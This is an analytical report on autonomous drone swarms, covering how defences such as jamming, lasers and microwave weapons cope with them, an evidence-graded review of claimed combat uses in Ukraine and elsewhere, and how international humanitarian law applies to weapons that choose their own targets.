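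The links between drones are another weakness. Horaira's simulated swarm usually coped when it lost half of its messages at random, but a jammer could block nearly every message in one area, perhaps just as the drones were dividing up tasks. The swarm would then behave more like a salvo until its members regained contact. According to the Hoover Institution note, jammed or falsified messages are a more serious concern within a largely autonomous swarm than on a link to a human controller.

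### Finding the launch site

A ground station's transmissions can reveal its position, and some drones broadcast their take-off point or the pilot's location. Receivers can sometimes detect a drone before it takes off if it is already transmitting, according to an article from NDU Press (2024), the US National Defense University's publisher. A standalone swarm that transmits nothing provides none of these clues.

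Defenders can still trace the drones' path back with radar or a network of microphones. This works well if the sensors detect the drones soon after take-off. If the drones have already flown for 20 minutes at 30 metres per second, they could have come from anywhere within 36 km, an area of about 4,000 square kilometres. Their direction when first detected narrows the search only if they have flown fairly straight.

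A swarm is easier to trace if its drones come back. A reconnaissance swarm with no external link has to return to deliver what it has found, and a defender who tracks it learns where it lands. An attack swarm whose drones all destroy themselves leaves only wreckage, which may reveal who made the drones but not necessarily where they took off.

A salvo of drones flying preset routes is just as hard to trace as a swarm, because the difficulty comes from the lack of transmissions. Coordination between the drones doesn't make them harder to trace, and if they coordinate by radio, they become easier to follow.

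### Stopping drones without jamming

Once defenders have located a drone, guns, rockets, missiles, lasers, microwave weapons and ramming drones work against it whether or not it has a pilot. But each of these defenses can run out, cost too much or take too long when many drones arrive together.

According to CNAS, a short-range missile costs $450,000 to $1 million and a simpler rocket costs under $20,000. For $450,000, an attacker could buy 375 drones like the $1,200 fibre-optic model that Ukraine's Azov brigade used in 2025. A large enough attack can defeat even a very accurate defence. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* describes a hypothetical army that produces 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of destroying its target, while the enemy flies 5,000 drone sorties. Even if the army fires every missile at a different drone, about 4,050 drones get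 through.

A laser needs only electricity for each shot, but it has to hold its beam on one drone long enough to damage it before turning to the next. Suppose it can reach 2 km, the drones fly at 30 metres per second, and each takes five seconds to destroy. The laser has about 67 seconds, enough to destroy 13. If 20 arrive together, seven get through even if it never misses. Dust, humidity and bad weather would weaken the beam and let more through.

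High-power microwave weapons can hit many drones at once with pulses of radio energy strong enough to disrupt or destroy electronics, so even drones without a radio link are vulnerable. CNAS says these weapons appear to be the only ones able to disable large swarms of small drones simultaneously.

Recent tests support this. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports that British soldiers brought down two swarms in a single engagement and disabled more than 100 drones over a series of trials. In June 2026, a US Army prototype brought down all 12 drones in a demonstration in New Mexico. In November, *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* (Morales, 2026) reported that a microwave weapon made by the Turkish defence company Aselsan had disabled 51 drones at once.

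These tests show that microwaves can disable drones that jamming can't stop, but they are weaker evidence of reliability. The British total excludes drones the weapon failed to disable. A weapon with an independent 80% chance of stopping each drone would still stop all 12 about 7% of the time. CNAS warns that American tests often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones and poor simulations of electromagnetic weapons, which creates false confidence.

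Microwave weapons also have a short range. The British weapon reaches up to 1 km, which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers in 33 seconds. CNAS therefore regards microwaves as a last line of defence. A large airbase would need several weapons, and the pulses could damage friendly electronics.

The British government estimates that a shot costs 10 pence, but that excludes the price of the weapon. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the general in charge of a year-long American trial is sceptical of cost-per-shot figures and gave the example of a $6 million system. If such a system fired 100 shots in its lifetime, each would cost $60,000 before maintenance and crew. The trial, of three lasers and one microwave weapon, should provide better figures on cost and performance.

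Coordination makes the defenders' task harder in a different way. In the earlier example of 20 drones sent against ten radar sites, suppose two drones were assigned to each site. Defenders who shot down half the drones at random would save 2.4 sites on average. If the swarm reassigned its surviving drones, the defenders might save none. But the survivors would have to agree on new targets, probably by radio and while under fire.

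## Has a standalone swarm been used in war?

No published evidence confirms that a standalone swarm has fought in a war, although Russia may have come close. The drones in such a swarm must coordinate with each other and operate without a ground station, and the best-known cases offer good evidence of only one of these. The main candidate is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly circled together before diving on a village, but V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so those seven may have been linked to a ground station. V2Us recovered in the autumn had no modems, but the May attack is the only group attack described in detail.

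Ukraine uses small groups of drones that coordinate with each other while an operator stays in contact, but writers disagree about whether these groups count as swarms.

### A loitering munition with a phone connection

Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed the V2U in September 2024, when tank-school cadets in Kazan, Russia, displayed what looked like several of them at a public event. The first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*. The drone launches from a catapult and carries a warhead of nearly 3 kg. Estimates of its range run from 40 to 80 km, and a petrol-engined version can fly at least 100 km.

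On 9 June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's main finding, that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The drone had a small Nvidia computer, a good camera and a large storage drive. The agency suggested that the drive held pictures of the ground, which the software could compare with the camera view to navigate despite jamming.

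The V2U also had a mobile network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, which an operator could use to watch the drone's video and fly it by hand. If the software works as described, the V2U of early 2025 could fly and attack with or without that link, so a group of them would have been standalone only in the loose sense, at most.

The agency did not address whether several V2Us can coordinate. The claim that they can comes mainly from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio and electronic-warfare expert known as "Flash", who works closely with the armed forces and has inspected recovered V2Us. In mid-May 2025 he estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. Calibre Defence cites his post of 16 May, which placed them in three areas of the front. They reportedly flew in groups of two to about six, which would mean roughly five to 25 groups a day. Beskrestnov thought Russia was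 using the flights both to attack and to train the drone's software.

### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025, in the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region, a "swarm of seven" V2Us apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a branch of Nova Poshta, a private Ukrainian parcel service, and people at a market nearby. The drones formed a circle, then dived at them. Beskrestnov said different colours painted on the wings helped the drones identify one another and stay in formation.

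CSIS gives a more confident account. It says the seven drones left a preplanned mission when they detected the vehicles and civilians, circled "autonomously" and made coordinated attacks. The researchers take this as a sign that the drones chose their own targets and made decisions as a group. But CSIS does not explain how anyone outside Russia learned the original plan, and without knowing it, no one could say that the drones had departed from it. The market may have been the intended target from the start.

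An operator could also have chosen the targets, and nothing in the published accounts rules this out. Ukrainian military intelligence described a V2U with a modem that June, and CSIS reports modems in drones recovered in June and July, so the seven drones in May probably had them too. The village had a working parcel office, so it may well have had mobile coverage. If it did, someone in Russia could have seen the vehicles on video and sent the drones down.

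The circle is better evidence of coordination than the dives are, but it has simpler explanations. Seven drones programmed before launch to circle the same point would also form a ring, and if they flew at different heights, they would not need to adjust to one another. To tell the difference, an observer would have to see one drone change its path and the others respond.

CSIS does describe such a response. It says that when air defences destroy one V2U, the others take evasive action and then regroup. If so, the V2U passes the test that separates a swarm from a salvo. But drones that each detected the same explosion or interceptor would scatter even without coordination, and Beskrestnov has reported that the Russians were training single V2Us to dodge interceptors. The regrouping is harder to explain without coordination, and it is the detail most worth checking against footage. CSIS gives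 no date or place for it.

### Painted wings

Photographs show V2U drones with wings painted in different colours. CSIS suggests that the drones use their cameras to tell one another apart by colour, which would let the group coordinate without sending signals. It adds that they fly in formations of six or seven at staggered heights, apparently to keep one another in view.

The idea is technically plausible. The drones in Silveria and colleagues' indoor experiment coordinated without exchanging messages, although they relied on an external tracking system instead of onboard vision. Outdoors, seven drones would have to recognise one another against cloud, trees and low sun.

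CSIS acknowledges that its explanation is an inference it can't confirm, but other parts of the same paper omit this caveat. The summary lists coordination "using visual markings" among observed battlefield behaviour, and the conclusion of the case study calls the V2U capable of collective behaviour. A reader who sees only the summary would get a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The paint could have other uses, such as helping crews tell the drones apart on video or helping developers study a formation afterwards. Long War Journal presumes that the drones could communicate with one another through their mobile or Wi-Fi equipment, in which case they would not need to recognise colours. The best evidence that they do would be software from a captured drone, written to detect painted wings. CSIS cites recovered software as evidence for other claims, such as Russian work on a cargo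 version, but not for this one.

Several publications repeat the story, but that doesn't mean several witnesses support it. Long War Journal names Beskrestnov as its source for the strike. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who saw six drones with coloured wings on 18 May, and its figures for daily launches and group sizes match Beskrestnov's. CSIS's account of the attack closely resembles his and names no second witness. Beskrestnov's account still deserves to be taken seriously, because he knows the subject well and has handled the wreckage.

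### The modem disappears

The strongest physical evidence came later, from V2Us recovered in October and November 2025. CSIS reports in its April 2026 paper that these drones had no modem or other external communication system. A group of them would be standalone in the strict sense if they coordinated.

CSIS does not say how many drones Ukrainian specialists examined. Two or three might have come from one unusual batch, while 50 from different parts of the front would show that Russia had changed the design. The reason for the change is also uncertain. Jamming may have prompted it, or Russia may have expected mobile operators to start blocking the SIM cards, which Ukraine had publicised in June.

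Removing the modem makes it more likely that the November drones flew without ground control, but less likely that they acted together. The May drones could have coordinated over the phone network, perhaps with a person's help. The November drones apparently could not, so they would have had to coordinate by sight or by a short-range signal that the examiners missed. The painted-wing theory was one of several explanations for how the May drones might have coordinated, and it is almost the only one left for the November drones.

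| Statement about the V2U | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| It has a computer, a camera and a large data drive | Recovered drones | Well established |
| It had a modem in June and July 2025 but not in October and November | Recovered drones, as reported by CSIS | Good, though the number examined is unknown |
| Its software can find and select targets | Ukrainian military intelligence and reports about its software | Likely, but nobody has published error rates |
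| Seven V2Us circled and dived at Velykyi Burluk | Beskrestnov's report | One expert's account |
| Those seven chose the targets themselves | Inference from how they flew | Uncertain, since an operator could have chosen |
| They kept formation by recognising painted wings | Inference from photographs | Plausible but unconfirmed |

### Does "not at scale" mean "not at all"?

In an assessment published on 2 June 2025, about two weeks after the sighting of the coloured wings, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It described the V2U launches as tests and repeated the estimate of 30 to 50 a day. Ukraine alone made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, or about 4,000 a day, so 50 launches a day would be a very small part of the drone war.

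More than a year later, RUSI reached a similar conclusion about swarms in particular. In a July 2026 commentary, it said that companies had demonstrated them "to an extent" in live-fire trials, but that nobody had used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. McAuliffe (2026), a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, agrees in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. She thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within the next few years.

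These assessments contradict CSIS less directly than they seem to. CSIS claims that Russia has "likely" fielded one fully autonomous drone, while the others deny that such drones, or swarms of them, are common. The Institute for the Study of War also wrote before the drones without modems were found, and RUSI does not discuss the V2U. Their assessments are good evidence that standalone swarms have not changed the war so far, but much weaker evidence about whether a few groups of V2Us have flown as standalone swarms.

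CSIS is sceptical about other Russian claims. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone manufacturer, has promoted swarms since 2021, including one in which a large drone would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded this swarm, and its Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm any use. Since Russia readily sends half-finished weapons to the front, CSIS concludes that the swarm probably never got beyond the concept stage. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

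Other Russian developers are still trying to build a swarm. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the American AI company Anthropic identified a group of them using its Claude model to create software for an autonomous swarm of attack drones. The report is not evidence that such a swarm has been used in combat.

### Six drones without antennas

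The clearest case of an attack without an external link is the July 2026 strike by a Molniya drone near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, the drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city since May.

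The missing antennas show that no pilot was steering by radio, but a simple drone on a preset route doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence that software chose the final target comes from inside the drones. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the Nvidia computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could see the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the types of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks. The officials and experts believe that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would pick out a tank.

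Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The photographs do not include the drone that killed the three people, and the public has only the officials' description of the code. The computers alone do not prove that the drones chose their own targets, because the same hardware could also match maps or follow a target that a person had chosen. Even so, this is better evidence about target choice than anything published on Velykyi Burluk, because it comes from the drones' software rather than from how they flew.

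How much the drone chose is debatable. If a person selected one petrol station and the software selected a tank within it, the person made most of the decision. Under the American directive, the tanks at one station might count as a group that an operator had chosen, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects. Tracking specific objects is a narrower ability than searching a district for targets.

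No account of the attack describes the six drones coordinating. They flew together, and Russia launched others in waves, but six copies of the same drone given the same route would also fly together. Based on the published evidence, the group was a salvo in which each drone could choose its own final aim point.

In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. CSIS had earlier written of civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded. Neither CSIS nor Long War Journal gives the number of dead or injured for Velykyi Burluk.

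### "Everything it sees will be killed"

A Ukrainian test, if it happened as claimed, would predate both Russian cases. According to a June 2026 report, Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The drones are said to have cut their communications after take-off, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the strikes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to one man, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field such weapons.

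Kokhanovskyy said that nobody could see the drones' video and that "everything it sees will be killed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. If nobody could see the video, somebody must have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a separate reconnaissance drone. Small Wars Journal does not explain how, but warns that weapons without a data link may leave little evidence.

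Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a small swarm, but it does not describe them sharing information or dividing up targets. If each drone attacked whatever it saw, they were independent autonomous weapons and might well have dived on the same soldier.

Ukraine has acknowledged more recent experiments. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets. In May 2025, Fedorov had also announced a "mothership" that could carry two small attack drones up to 300 km and find targets for them. Its maker reported the first autonomous missions that month. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the system was, because it was still in testing.

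### How Ukraine can have swarms and not have them

Fink and Westlake wrote for CEPA that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. They were referring mainly to Swarmer's software, which they help develop. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, explains how one Ukrainian unit used the software.

A typical mission had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs. The operator gave them an area to search for a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone mapped a route for the other two, which then decided between them which would drop its bomb and when. If one ran low on battery, the others adapted. The mission needed three people, and an officer in the unit said it would have taken nine without the software. His unit had used the system more than a hundred times. Other units had flown up to eight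 drones, and the company had tested 25.

These drones coordinate, because the condition of one changes what another does, so they are a small swarm by the definition used here. Tollast, who wrote the RUSI commentary, told the newspaper that the missions fell short of what many people would call a full swarm, which might mean hundreds of drones moving and reacting together. He still thought even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive. He and the two CEPA writers can therefore disagree about whether to call this a swarm even if they agree about what happened over the trench.

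According to Fink and Westlake, an operator approves each strike by the Swarmer groups, but the drones can keep navigating and dividing up tasks when communications fail. That would make them standalone in the loose sense for at least part of a mission. Neither article describes a strike that the drones completed after losing contact.

The accounts also leave some doubt about who chooses the target. Swarmer told the newspaper that a human ultimately decides whether to fire, but the officer said the operator gives the drones an area to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted". A person has chosen the trench if the operator looks at it before giving that command, but if the command is given in advance, the software determines what counts as a trench.

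The missions depended on communication between the drones, but at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Horaira's simulation points to the same risk.

Many of Ukraine's autonomous strikes are made by single drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, quotes Lorenz Meier, the head of the drone-software company Auterion, as saying that drones with its technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Those drones operate one at a time. Meier added that a human commander always checks a target found by AI before allowing a strike. The Ukrainian armed forces said they were unable to comment, so the company is the only source for the figure.

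### Other wars and demonstrations

The same questions help in assessing other events that people cite as examples of swarming: how many drones took part, how they were linked, who chose the targets, and who is the source for the account.

| Event | Drones | External link | Who chose the targets | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, California, 2016 | 103 | Unclear | No attack | US Department of Defense |
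| CODE, Arizona, 2018 | Up to six, with simulated threats | Testers restricted or cut it | Commander set the goals; targets were simulated | DARPA |
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Not required, according to the UN panel | Unclear | UN panel of experts |
| Gaza, 2021 | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Israeli officials, through local media |
| OFFSET, Tennessee, 2021 | 130 real, 30 simulated | One operator in contact | No real attack | Raytheon, a contractor |
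| Operation Spiderweb, Russia, 2025 | 117 | Operators connected remotely | People, in advance | Ukrainian government, with film and satellite images of the damage |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | One V-BAT and several Hornets | Relayed from a ground station | Software shared out assigned targets | Shield AI |
| Maryland, 2026 | Five | Video until the operator locked on | Operator | Auterion, with a Bloomberg reporter present |

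In a test of the American Perdix project, three fighter jets released very small drones in flight. The Defense Department said the drones made decisions together and were "self-healing", meaning the group closed up when a drone dropped out. That suggests real coordination, but the drones were unarmed and flew over a test range.

CODE is the closest precedent for a standalone swarm. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it to find out whether drones could keep working together when communications failed. In the 2018 tests in Arizona, a commander at first supervised a few drones as they faced simulated threats. When the testers degraded or cut the link, the drones kept to the commander's goals and continued to divide tasks among themselves.

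OFFSET, another DARPA programme, focused on swarm size instead. In its final experiment, one person directed 130 real drones and ground robots around a mock town. Because the swarm was supervised, the experiment is weak evidence of what the machines would have done alone.

The drones in the two American tests of 2026 were less independent than headlines suggested. In the Oklahoma test, Shield AI's software recalculated routes and reassigned targets in flight, but the largest drone, the V-BAT, spent the test relaying messages, including updated tasks, between a ground station and the faster Hornets. Such a relay is a way to keep an external link working under jamming rather than do without one. Yet a Ukrainian news report on the test, based on the manufacturer's announcement, was presented as an explanation of why an operator is no longer needed.

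In Maryland, five quadcopters lined up in a V opposite a 1984 British tank. The operator marked five spots on the tank in the picture from the leading drone and pressed a button. Terminal guidance then steered all five drones over the last 200 metres without the operator, and they hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

Auterion's live-fire test in Florida, which used inflatable tanks as targets, was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 companies. In a June 2026 trial, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, but commanders were in contact with the drones and rejected the targets. A defence official believed the software had reverted to earlier training, in which it had learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. The official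 also said the Pentagon had not yet found a company that could do everything a swarm requires.

### Turkey, Israel, Iran and China

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used armed drones, including the small Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating troops the year before. The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. Many news reports described this as the first autonomous killing by a drone. But the panel did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target, or describe several Kargu-2s coordinating. The drones may also have had a data connection when they were used, even if they didn't need one. The manufacturer, STM, says the Kargu-2 can't attack without an operator's order.

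Israeli officials told local media in 2021 that the military had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. To Vima notes that the military seems not to have discussed swarming since, which led some specialists to suspect technical problems. The military declined to comment. An official claim of combat use is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's, but without knowing what information the drones exchanged or what their operators did, outsiders can't tell whether they were a swarm or several drones flown by separate pilots.

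Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones, more than most of these cases, but they probably coordinated less with each other. RUSI calls the operation "swarm-like" and credits open-source autopilot software and machine vision for part of its success. President Zelensky said at the time that the operation had as many operators as drones, so human pilots may have done the coordinating.

Iran has launched even larger groups, including about 170 drones towards Israel in one night in April 2024, by the Israeli military's count. Such drones normally fly preset routes, and there is no good evidence that these adjusted to one another in flight, so the attack counts as a salvo rather than a swarm.

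No well-sourced case of a Chinese swarm in combat has emerged, although China has publicly shown more film of drone groups than almost any other country. In 2017 the state-owned electronics group CETC announced a flight of 119 small fixed-wing drones, and in 2020 it released film of a truck launching drones from a bank of tubes. RUSI warns that some imagined scenarios of Chinese swarms over Taiwan are based on drone light shows. The CETC flights were military research, not entertainment, but film of a launch can't show what the drones would do if one crashed or they lost contact with the ground.

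## Would an attack by such a swarm be lawful?

No treaty specifically bans standalone swarms. Whether an attack by one is lawful depends mostly on whether a person or the swarm chooses the targets, and on how much can change before the drones strike. A short flight to a known military site raises few new legal problems. A swarm that searches for its own targets is much harder to justify, because the commander has to judge every strike in advance and can't call off the attack if that judgement is wrong. An army could probably use such a swarm lawfully only against unmistakably military equipment, in places with few or no civilians.

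### Is it an autonomous weapon at all?

Three hypothetical swarms have no external link. The first flies to the coordinates of an ammunition depot. The second pursues a tank column that an officer picked out on reconnaissance video. The third searches a district for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds.

The ICRC and US Department of Defense definitions, introduced earlier, both depend on whether the weapon selects its own targets. A third definition comes from the CCW's group of governmental experts, which adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator involved. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said just before the adoption that the definition includes a weapon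 that determines what to attack within a class of targets, but not one used against a formation that people have identified themselves.

| Swarm | ICRC | US Department of Defense | CCW group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to the depot | Not an autonomous weapon; autonomous navigation alone does not count | Semi-autonomous; an operator chose the target | Outside the definition |
| Pursues the chosen column | Not an autonomous weapon if it only follows targets defined beforehand | Semi-autonomous; a particular formation counts as chosen | Outside, because people chose the group |
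| Searches for launchers | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon; a type of target does not count as chosen | Inside |

The definitions agree on these three but could differ on a swarm able to fly all three missions. The CCW chair said that a system's capabilities are what matter, which suggests that such a swarm would count even on a flight to the depot. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives more weight to intended use. It generally requires senior officials to approve a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes before development and again before fielding.

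The second swarm can also turn into the third during a flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, a tank could by then be 10 km away in any direction, anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. The drones might be unable to tell the original tanks from others of the same model. An officer chose the formation, but the drones would now be choosing individual tanks, and the directive doesn't make clear whether that still counts as the officer's choice.

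Someone who launches a swarm must follow the same rules as a pilot or a gunner, whether or not the swarm counts as standalone. For example, sending a swarm to fixed coordinates would be unlawful if the commander knew that the building there was only a school.

### What the commander has to know at launch

These rules belong to international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of them. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, while the United States and Türkiye are not. The ICRC considers the main rules binding on everyone as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation. Türkiye, however, told the CCW group that accepting the group's text did not mean recognising all the rules in it as settled custom.

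The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A commander who launches a swarm therefore has to know that any object the drones may strike will meet this test at the moment of the strike. A tank will probably still meet it an hour after launch, but some objects may stop meeting it sooner. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike.

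A soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. States disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. Using many drones makes the problem worse because, if none of them can recognise surrender or injury, a swarm sent against troops may leave no survivors. That could violate the ban on fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

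Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. At launch, the commander needs to know roughly who will be near the target and what destroying it is worth, and both can change. A family may stop beside a rocket launcher, or the battle may move on so that the launcher no longer matters much. Planners can study the depot's surroundings in advance, but for the launcher hunt they have to consider every place where a launcher might stand.

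Article 57 of the Protocol also requires precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The commander therefore needs recent intelligence and needs to understand how the drones' sensors will perform in that day's weather. While the drones are in flight, the intelligence gets older and the weather may change.

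When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A swarm that ranks its own targets would therefore have to take the danger to civilians into account. The drone in the Swedish test ranked vehicles by their military value, which would not be enough to satisfy this rule.

### Checks that nobody can finish before launch

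The ICRC holds that people must make all these judgements before they activate the weapon. They have to be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, and wherever in the area and whenever in the flight it happens.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute article that this can't work for verification. He divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information about a target, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. The fourth can't be done until a drone has found something, because knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object in view is a rocket launcher. Sari concludes that the machine must do part of the verification. He adds that if the law reserved every legal judgement to people, no weapon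 that selects its own targets could be lawful, a position the ICRC does not take.

Sari is right that some checking has to continue after launch, but this doesn't show that any particular machine can do it well enough. The ICRC's approach also works as written for some missions. For example, a commander who knows that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships knows before launch what the drones will find.

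The two positions lead to similar limits for a swarm without an external link. Sari offers three ways to meet the obligations that arise after launch. The weapon could hand control back to a person, which this swarm can't do. It could make the judgements itself, but he notes wide agreement that current systems can't judge proportionality. Or it could break off whenever an attack calls for a judgement it can't make, such as when it detects a civilian car beside the target. This swarm could use the third option, but that would protect only the civilians the drones detect.

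### The duty to call off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

Suppose a commander sends the launcher-hunting swarm into a district that its residents have left. Ten minutes later, a scout reports that buses full of evacuees have driven back into the district. If the commander could still contact the drones, the commander would have to recall them or keep them away from the buses. But without a link, the commander can do nothing for the rest of the flight, despite knowing that the attack may have become unlawful.

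The argument that such a swarm is unlawful starts from how long the attack lasts. On the ICRC's reading, an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the duty to cancel it lasts for the whole flight. Instructions given beforehand are not enough, because a separate duty to cancel would then have little point. An army that chooses a weapon it can't stop has therefore made it impossible for itself to comply with that duty.

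The words "becomes apparent" can't be meant to let an army escape the duty by cutting its own link, even though a defender of the swarm could argue that nothing becomes apparent to a commander who receives no video. Article 57 also requires other precautions, and the ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a weapon with a link would let the commander stop the attack and spare civilians, the commander may have to use that one.

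A better defence is that the law does not require the impossible. The ICRC's version of the customary rule requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack, although the word "feasible" does not appear in Article 57(2)(b) itself. After ten minutes, the commander in the example has no feasible way to cancel. The legal question is then whether the launch was lawful, and whether the army could reasonably have kept a link to the drones. Heavy jamming would be a good reason for going without one, unlike saving a few pilots. Even then, the commander would have to consider waiting, using another weapon or giving the drones a smaller area.

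The ICRC does not consider a weapon unlawful just because it can't be recalled. If users can't intervene, it says, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or disable itself, and a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose. The American directive similarly requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request operator input, so a swarm with no link would have to stop. A time limit shortens the danger, but the evacuees would still be at risk if the drones reached them before it expired.

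### Nobody can recall a shell either

A gunner can't stop a shell after firing it, but Article 57(2)(b) does not outlaw artillery. By the same reasoning, it would not outlaw a swarm merely because no one can call it back. Whether the comparison holds depends on how long the weapon is in the air, how large an area it can strike and who chooses the target.

A shell takes about a minute to travel 20 km, while a drone flying at 15 metres per second takes 22 minutes. If civilians arrive at a target at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that they arrive during a one-minute flight is about 0.8%, and during a one-hour flight about 39%. But flight time alone can't determine whether an attack is lawful. A cruise missile travelling 1,000 km at 880 km/h is in the air for 68 minutes, and early models couldn't receive a recall order.

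The size of the search area makes a larger difference. A shell or a cruise missile is meant to hit one place, which planners can study beforehand. Twenty drones flying at 15 metres per second, each watching a strip 1 km wide, could search up to 1,080 square kilometres in an hour, which is more than the area of Berlin. If that area contains ten possible targets, and civilians arrive at each at the same average rate as before, the chance that civilians arrive at one or more of the targets within the hour is over 99%.

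| Weapon | Time before impact | Where it may strike | Who fixes the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell fired 20 km | About 1 minute | Near the aim point | A person |
| Cruise missile without a link, fired 1,000 km | 68 minutes | Near the aim point | A person |
| Swarm sent to a depot 20 km away | 22 minutes | Near the coordinates | A person |
| Swarm sent after a column 20 km away | 22 minutes, plus any search | Wherever the column may have gone | A person, if the drones can still recognise the column |
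| Swarm hunting launchers | An hour or more | Up to 1,080 square kilometres in an hour | The drones, within a class that people set |

The comparison with a shell works well for the depot. For the column, it works only while the tanks stay together. It fails for the launcher hunt because nobody has judged the particular target, whereas a gunner's commander has judged what the shell is meant to hit.

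Homing missiles are a closer comparison, since some find their target only after launch. The Department of Defense classes these "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous when their users follow procedures that maximize the chance that the sensor will find only targets an operator has chosen. A search across a whole district does not meet that condition, because it makes the sensors more likely to find other targets.

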